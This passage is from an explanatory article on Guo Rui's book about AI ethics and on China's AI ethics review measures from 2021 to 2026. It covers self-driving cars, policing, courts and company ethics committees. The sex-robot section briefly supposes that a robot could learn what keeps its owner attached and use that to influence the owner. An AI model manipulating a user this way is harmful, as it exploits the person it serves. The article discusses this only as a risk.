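Luo and Mei's principles are also difficult to put into practice. Li had discussed Rebecca Davnall's argument that a car in trouble should brake in a straight line, partly because it lacks the information to determine that swerving would do less harm. Luo and Mei use this example to attack Li's classification, but they do not answer the point about information. Their second principle requires the car to recognise instantly who is breaking the law, and their third requires it to compare injuries that have not happened yet. They are right that somebody must decide beforehand what the car does, but braking in a straight line is also such a decision, and it requires much less from the sensors.

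Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving, as Luo and Mei describe it, gives human life priority over other interests and forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics. Xu Yingjin objects to similar German guidelines from 2017 because they leave no room for local custom, and suggests that some cultures might not put a boy's life above a sacred shrine. Xu therefore wants surveys of how drivers in different parts of China react in emergencies. But a survey could just as easily record a local prejudice, and a programmer who copied the results would make that prejudice permanent.

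Guo ends the chapter with the question of who is responsible for what the machine decides. Luo and Mei expect responsibility to move from the user to the producer as cars become more capable, with or without a moral algorithm. They add that the company that wrote the code would not be to blame for its moral content if the public or the government had set the rule. China Daily reported that, under Chinese guidelines of July 2025, a fully automated system is expected to take full responsibility for safe driving unless the driver actively intervenes. That protects the passenger, but a system has no money and cannot go to prison, so a court would still have to decide which company is responsible.

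### Sex robots

A sex robot combines a humanlike body with sensors, motors and conversation software. Guo's chapter starts with the robot "as a control system". In engineering, a control system measures something, compares the result with a target and adjusts its behaviour. A sex robot could detect touch or speech and change its movements or replies to please the user. Guo may also have meant control over people, since a robot that learns what keeps its owner attached could influence the owner.

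The second heading concerns the grounds for regulation. The English contents list uses "control" in both headings, but the Chinese uses 控制 for controlling a machine and 管制 for regulating an activity. Regulation is harder to justify here than in the earlier cases, because the user is usually an adult acting in private and the robot, as far as anyone knows, feels nothing. The easiest grounds to defend are safety and the protection of intimate data. Harm to other people through the attitudes that the robots encourage is more contested. Ma Zhonghong, in *人工智能与性别伦理*, argues that AI can reinforce the old pattern of the man as subject and the woman as object, but also that digital youth culture, combined with new technology, is weakening the basis of traditional ideas about gender.

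Guo closes with the debate over master and slave, probably an allusion to Hegel. Hegel's master wants recognition from another person, but is not satisfied by recognition from someone who is not free to refuse it. Applied to a sex robot, the argument would be that the agreement the owner has bought is meaningless because the robot could not have refused. This objection would hold even if the robot had no feelings. If robots did come to have feelings, treating them as slaves would wrong them as well.

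### Policing and face recognition

The title of the chapter on public decisions refers to the Sirens, the singers of Greek myth who lured sailors onto the rocks. In the English contents list they sing in the ear of "power", but the Chinese list on 民商法律网 has the word for "rights", which sounds the same in Chinese. "Power" makes better sense because the chapter is about officials who might trust AI too readily.

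Predictive policing programs use past crime records to forecast where offences will happen or who may commit them. But those records depend partly on where the police patrol. If two districts have the same amount of crime but one has twice as many patrols, officers might record 40 offences there and 20 in the other. A program that allocates patrols in proportion to the records will keep sending two-thirds of them to the first district, where officers will again record 40 offences. The forecast will appear accurate every year, even though both districts have the same amount of crime.

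Face recognition turns an image of a face into a set of numbers and measures how close it is to others on file. A phone compares its user with one stored face, while a police camera may compare every passer-by with a list of wanted people. As in fraud detection, nearly everyone checked is innocent, so even a small error rate means that most matches are wrong. Error rates may also differ between groups. A 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini, described in the article translated by CSIS, found that commercial programs misjudged the sex of black women up to 35% of the time and did much better with white people. The study tested how well programs guess sex, not how well they identify individuals, but it showed that a good average can hide a poor result for one group.

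Guo Bing brought China's first civil case on face recognition against a Hangzhou wildlife park. According to Lao Dongyan's *“人脸识别第一案”判决的法理分析*, he bought an annual pass in April 2019 and gave his fingerprints. The park then switched to face recognition and told cardholders that they could not enter normally without registering. The first court awarded him 1,038 yuan and ordered the park to delete his facial data, but rejected his other claims. Lao welcomes the courts' recognition of a right to deletion but thinks they read the law in favour of business, which gives people little incentive to sue and does little to deter companies. National measures that took effect in June 2025 bar organisations from making face recognition the only means of verification, as the park had, where another method would serve the same purpose.

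Guo's final heading here is about escaping dependence on "simplification". He puts the word in quotation marks, and it may come from the political scientist James C. Scott, who argued that states reduce complicated societies to a few things they can count and then do damage by governing according to those counts. For example, an official who relies on a district's crime score for long enough may stop collecting other information, such as what residents are afraid of, and then have nothing to check the score against.

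### Courts

Court software can transcribe hearings, find similar cases, draft routine documents and suggest a sentence by comparing the facts with past judgments. An article on algorithmic harm that CSIS translated includes assisted sentencing among the increasingly common uses of algorithms, and argues that regulation should vary with the type and severity of the harm. Transcription errors are usually easy to find and correct, but a sentencing suggestion is more serious because it may reproduce the bias of earlier judges while looking like a neutral average.

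Guo then asks whether algorithms will replace judging. The case for replacement is strongest in small, repetitive disputes, where people may care more about a quick and consistent answer than about who gives it. Alibaba's pilot handled a high share of small claims, which is evidence that a program can process such disputes in bulk, but not that it decides them correctly. Judges also face questions that past cases do not settle, such as whether an old rule still makes sense or whether a witness is lying. Judges also owe the losing side reasons, and a prediction that most judges would rule against someone is not a reason why that person should lose.

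In December 2022, the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that allows judges to use AI results for reference only and bars AI from deciding cases in their place, however advanced the technology becomes. A judge still formally decides each case, but a busy judge who accepts nearly every suggestion has handed over much of the decision to the software. A court could check for this by tracking how often judges depart from the software's suggestions and whether they give reasons when they follow them.

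The chapter's last heading is about leaving the "brave new world", a reference to Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that gives up freedom for comfort and order. Most of Guo's other cases also begin with a technical system and turn to something its engineers cannot supply, such as moral agency, social diversity or a person who will take responsibility for a crash. In nearly all of them, the harm depends on how much authority people give to the machine's output, and the person harmed often had no say in that.

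## Risk management, ethics committees and the book's reception, 2020–2026

Guo's ninth chapter is about how organisations should manage the risks of relying on machines. According to the contents list on 民商法律网, it covers indicators of ethical risk, best practice in managing that risk, and the AI ethics committee, with companies as the example.

The best evidence of what Guo argued about committees is a citation in *人工智能伦理问题的现状分析与对策*, a 2021 article by Zhang Zhaoxiang, Zhang Jiyu and Tan Tieniu in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They cite pages 190–195 of Guo's book when recommending that AI companies and research institutes set up ethics committees. These committees would lead the assessment and monitoring of ethical risks and respond to them in real time, throughout design, development and use. The cited pages are near the end of the book, so the passage probably comes from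 the chapter's last part.

### Continuous risk management

An indicator of ethical risk is something an organisation can observe or count that suggests harm is becoming more likely. Guo's list of indicators is not known. In an invented example, a company tests a program that shortlists job applicants. It picks 200 of 1,000 men and 190 of 1,000 equally qualified women, so the women's rate is 95% of the men's, and a reviewer approves the program. The company then retrains it every month on its managers' latest hiring decisions. A year later the program picks 200 men and 140 women, and the ratio has fallen to 70%.

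This problem did not exist before launch, so a single approval at that stage could not have caught it. A company that measured the ratio every month, and had agreed to investigate if it fell below 85%, would have noticed in time to act.

Building an ethical rule into the program, as supporters of moral algorithms propose, would only partly help. Programmers could make the program shortlist men and women at equal rates, but if managers then interviewed only the men, the company would still be discriminating. Risk management can cover the managers' decisions as well as the program.

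The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 illustrates the same difference. According to Zhang and colleagues, the sensors had not failed, but Uber had designed the system to ignore obstacles it classified as leaves or plastic bags, so that passengers would be more comfortable. If so, a program for weighing one life against another would have made no difference, because the system had already classified the obstacle as one to ignore. A risk manager could have asked how often the system ignored real obstacles, and who had decided how many such errors to accept for a smoother ride.

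People can learn to satisfy an indicator without fixing the underlying problem. The hiring company could restore its ratio by shortlisting women whom nobody intends to interview. It would then need a second indicator, such as the share of women it hires, and someone willing to look for ways people might get around that one too.

*人工智能的伦理风险及其治理* ("Ethical Risk of AI and Its Governance"), an article in a Beihang University journal, makes a very similar case. It traces ethical risks to algorithms, data and applications, and concludes that "continuous risk management" is the better way to govern AI. Its examples include targeted marketing, self-driving cars and news recommendation, all of which are in Guo's book. But the journal's abstract lists no author, so the article can't safely be used as evidence of Guo's views.

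The chapter's second part, on best practice, presumably describes methods that other organisations could copy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a national ethics committee should regularly select the AI industry's best practices, to spread good ways of assessing and controlling risk. Any such selection would need evidence of results. Some companies publish accounts of their own work. For example, the Chinese AI company SenseTime describes its ethics organisation and practice in *商汤科技AI伦理与治理前沿实践* (2022). But companies have an obvious reason to report their successes in more detail than their failures.

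Two themes of the book's closing discussion, alertness to risk and planning a response, fit the method of the ninth chapter. Risk management may make injuries less likely, but a company can follow every procedure carefully and still injure someone. Law, the remaining theme, is therefore also needed to determine who must compensate the victim.

### From guidance to compulsory review

After the book came out, China moved from general ethical guidance to compulsory review of some AI projects. No source shows that Guo's book influenced these rules. SenseTime had set up its ethics committee in January 2020, seven months before the book, and hospitals had used such committees for much longer, so a resemblance between the book and the rules is weak evidence of influence.

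On 25 September 2021, the national expert committee that had issued the eight principles of 2019 took the first step by publishing a set of ethical norms. According to the science ministry's notice, *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), the norms are meant to bring ethics into the whole life cycle of AI. They contain six basic requirements, including fairness, privacy and human control, and 18 specific ones for managing, developing, supplying and using AI. "Managing" includes making policy and standards, and "using" includes buying and operating a product, so the norms cover officials as well as, for example, a hospital that only purchases its software. The norms offer guidance but do not set up a review procedure.

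Beijing Review (2023) reported that the 2023 trial measures on science and technology ethics review made ethics committees mandatory and specifically included AI in their work. Article 4 requires organisations to set up a committee if their research in AI, medicine or the life sciences touches ethically sensitive fields. The measures list seven kinds of high-risk research, four of which call for AI ethics review. This put AI under much the same system as medical research, where a committee examines a project before it starts.

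In August 2025 the industry ministry and ten other bodies published draft measures that applied only to AI. *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, shows that the draft required ethics committees only at organisations "with the necessary prerequisites". An organisation could have read this as allowing it to avoid forming a committee by claiming it lacked staff or money.

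The final version took effect on 3 April 2026, again on a trial basis. It drops that phrase and refers back to Article 4 of the 2023 measures. *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, on the Chinese technology policy website Geopolitechs, includes an unofficial translation. The accompanying commentary says that all universities, research institutions and companies engaged in AI development must have a committee, which is too broad because the duty under Article 4 depends on whether the research is sensitive.

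### Who reviews which projects

Under the 2026 measures, the leader of an AI project that may pose ethical risks applies to the organisation's committee for ethics review. If the organisation has no committee, or its committee cannot do the review, the application goes to an outside "service centre" that the organisation has engaged. People who work for no organisation must also use a service centre. Local authorities and government departments may set up these centres, which must have full-time staff.

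The application must cover the project's data sources, algorithms, expected uses and likely users, and include an assessment of ethical risks and a plan for dealing with them. At least five committee members meet to consider it and normally decide within 30 days. They can approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. Two members can review a project that carries no more risk than daily life, but if they disagree or give a negative opinion, it goes through the full procedure.

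Three kinds of project need a second review by outside experts after the committee has approved them:

1. Systems that integrate humans and machines and have a significant effect on behaviour, emotions or health.
2. Models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people.
3. Highly autonomous decision systems for situations involving risks to safety or health.

Companies run by the central government apply to the relevant government department for this review, and most others apply to provincial authorities. The experts examine whether the committee's opinion was reasonable and complied with the rules, and the committee then makes the final decision based on their advice.

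The driverless car among Guo's cases would almost certainly belong in the third group. The news recommender could belong in the second, but it might still avoid expert review, because the measures allow an exemption where existing rules on recommendation or generative AI already make ethical compliance a condition of registration or approval. Some sex robots might fall into the first group, depending on how officials interpret "integration". Software that suggests prison sentences does not clearly fit any group, although few programs could affect a person's life more. The government can revise the list, and sentencing software would be a sensible addition.

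### The measures beside the book's proposals

The 2026 measures contain something close to each topic in Guo's ninth chapter and closing discussion. This comparison is based on his headings and the Geopolitechs translation of the measures, so it shows that the two share subjects, but not necessarily reasoning.

| Topic in the book | Closest provision in the 2026 measures |
|---|---|
| Indicators of ethical risk | Six criteria for reviewers: human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceability and privacy |
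| Best practice | Support for ethics standards, shared data sets, and tools for assessing and auditing risk |
| Company ethics committee | A committee with its own staff, funding and premises, including experts in AI, ethics and law |
| Alertness to risk | Project leaders report changes in risk; committees generally review projects again within 12 months, or within 6 for those on the expert list |
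| Planning a response | A plan for prevention and emergencies with each application; urgent reviews generally within 72 hours |
| The role of law | Penalties under existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress |

The match is closest on continuing review. A committee can suspend or end a project it has approved, which fits the passage Zhang and colleagues drew from Guo. In the hiring example, an annual review would probably have come too late to prevent most of the harm. The project leader's duty to report changes in risk would matter more, but it works only if someone measures those changes.

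The six criteria are less precise than indicators. For example, a reviewer asks whether the developers have taken measures against discrimination, but the criteria do not specify how large a gap between men and women is acceptable. Each company therefore chooses its own measure and threshold, though a national rule could hardly set one figure for hiring, lending and medical diagnosis.

China's cybersecurity standards committee issued further guidelines on 19 May 2026. Li, a lawyer, writes in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that they identify six ethical risks, including weakened human oversight, distorted knowledge and algorithmic discrimination. The committee calls for human oversight in high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and education, and warns users not to rely too much on AI. Li calls these the first guidelines to cover AI's full life cycle, but the 2021 norms were already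 meant to do that. The newer features are the practical detail and the inclusion of AI agents and humanoid robots.

The final measures improved on the draft by making privacy a separate criterion and barring a service centre from carrying out both the first and the second review of the same project. But they seem to cover a narrower range of risks. The draft, in CSET's translation, told applicants to assess the risks of "intended use, misuse, and abuse", while the final text mentions only risks from the expected application. Under the final wording, the developers of a face recognition system for opening office doors could more easily leave out of their assessment the chance that an employer will use it to record how long people spend in the toilet.

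The measures differ most from Guo's position on how people use AI after it is developed. They cover research, development and other "science and technology activities", while Guo's claim about autonomy also covers the role that society gives a system. If an insurer bought a finished scoring program and told staff never to question the score, it is unclear whether the measures would require an ethics review of that use. The 2021 norms and the May 2026 guidelines do address use, but only as guidance.

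The role of law also remains unsettled. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but that no official draft of a comprehensive AI law had appeared. Scholars have written their own drafts. One, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would create a dedicated regulator and require licences for high-risk AI, which would take the decision on those projects away from the developer's own ethics committee. Another, from China University of Political Science and Law, favours regulating AI according to risk.

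The ethics measures do help the law in one way, by requiring reviewers to check that developers log their data, algorithms and models at each stage. A log may not explain why a neural network produced a certain answer, but it can show which version was running, what data went into it and whether anyone ignored a warning. A court could use these records to decide which company was at fault, even without the full explanation hoped for in the 2018 white paper.

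### Can a company's committee judge the company?

The main objection to Guo's company ethics committee is that the company pays for it. A delivery firm, for example, might want a new program that would raise profits by giving riders less time for each trip. Some committee members may be employees whose promotion depends on the managers who want the program. They could approve it without being dishonest, but if they give the firm the benefit of the doubt every time, the committee becomes a formality.

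Yang Jin and Du Yanyong, of Tongji University, study a wider version of this problem in *人工智能伦理漂洗现象及其治理*. They define "ethics washing" by its insincere motive and false result, and list producers' pursuit of profit and unequal information among its causes. Unequal information makes committees especially hard to judge, because outsiders cannot tell whether a committee that never rejects a project is useless or so good that engineers fix problems before applying.

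As safeguards, the rules require organisations to take effective steps to let their committees work independently, and the 2023 measures require some members from outside the organisation. Committees must register with the government and submit annual reports. Organisations and authorities must also provide channels for reporting violations. For the riskiest projects, the expert review lets people outside the company overrule a lax committee.

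Defenders of the measures have mostly addressed a different concern, that review will burden business. China Daily's *Ethical oversight aims at AI for common good* (2026) argues that services such as risk monitoring, testing and certification will lower compliance costs, particularly for smaller firms. In an interview republished by China Daily (2026), the mathematician Zeng Tieyong says that clear baseline rules leave industry room to innovate and keep regulation from becoming excessive. Both may be right about costs, but lower costs do not ensure that reviews are independent. A service centre that depends on fees from the organisations it reviews could have the same reason to be lenient as an internal committee.

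The expert review is the strongest safeguard, but it applies only to listed projects. For other projects, the project leader first judges whether the work poses an ethical risk, and the company's committee then decides. The measures do not require committees to publish their decisions or annual reports. Even a yearly count of projects approved, changed and rejected, with a short reason for each rejection, would help outsiders judge whether a committee has any real effect.

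It is too early to know how the committees perform. In May 2026 the industry ministry launched a pilot programme for AI ethics review and services, starting in provinces with national pilot zones for AI, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务先导计划启动*. On 26 August a vice minister told a press conference that the government was still organising several cities to carry out reviews, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

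### Reception

The book seems to have attracted little published discussion. No independent review or record of its use in teaching has surfaced. The only known responses are the notice from Guo's own institute and the 2021 citation by Zhang and colleagues, one of whose three authors, Zhang Jiyu, belonged to Guo's law school. They adopted Guo's proposal for committees but, unlike him, classed present-day AI as a tool, arguing that it has no free will and so cannot bear responsibility.

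*中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* (侯, 2022) surveys Chinese research on AI ethics from July 2017 to January 2021, a period that includes the book's publication. Its abstract highlights the work of Chen Xiaoping, who chaired the ethics committee of China's AI association, and debates over whether AI can be a subject and over Confucian ethics for robots. The abstract does not mention Guo or risk management.
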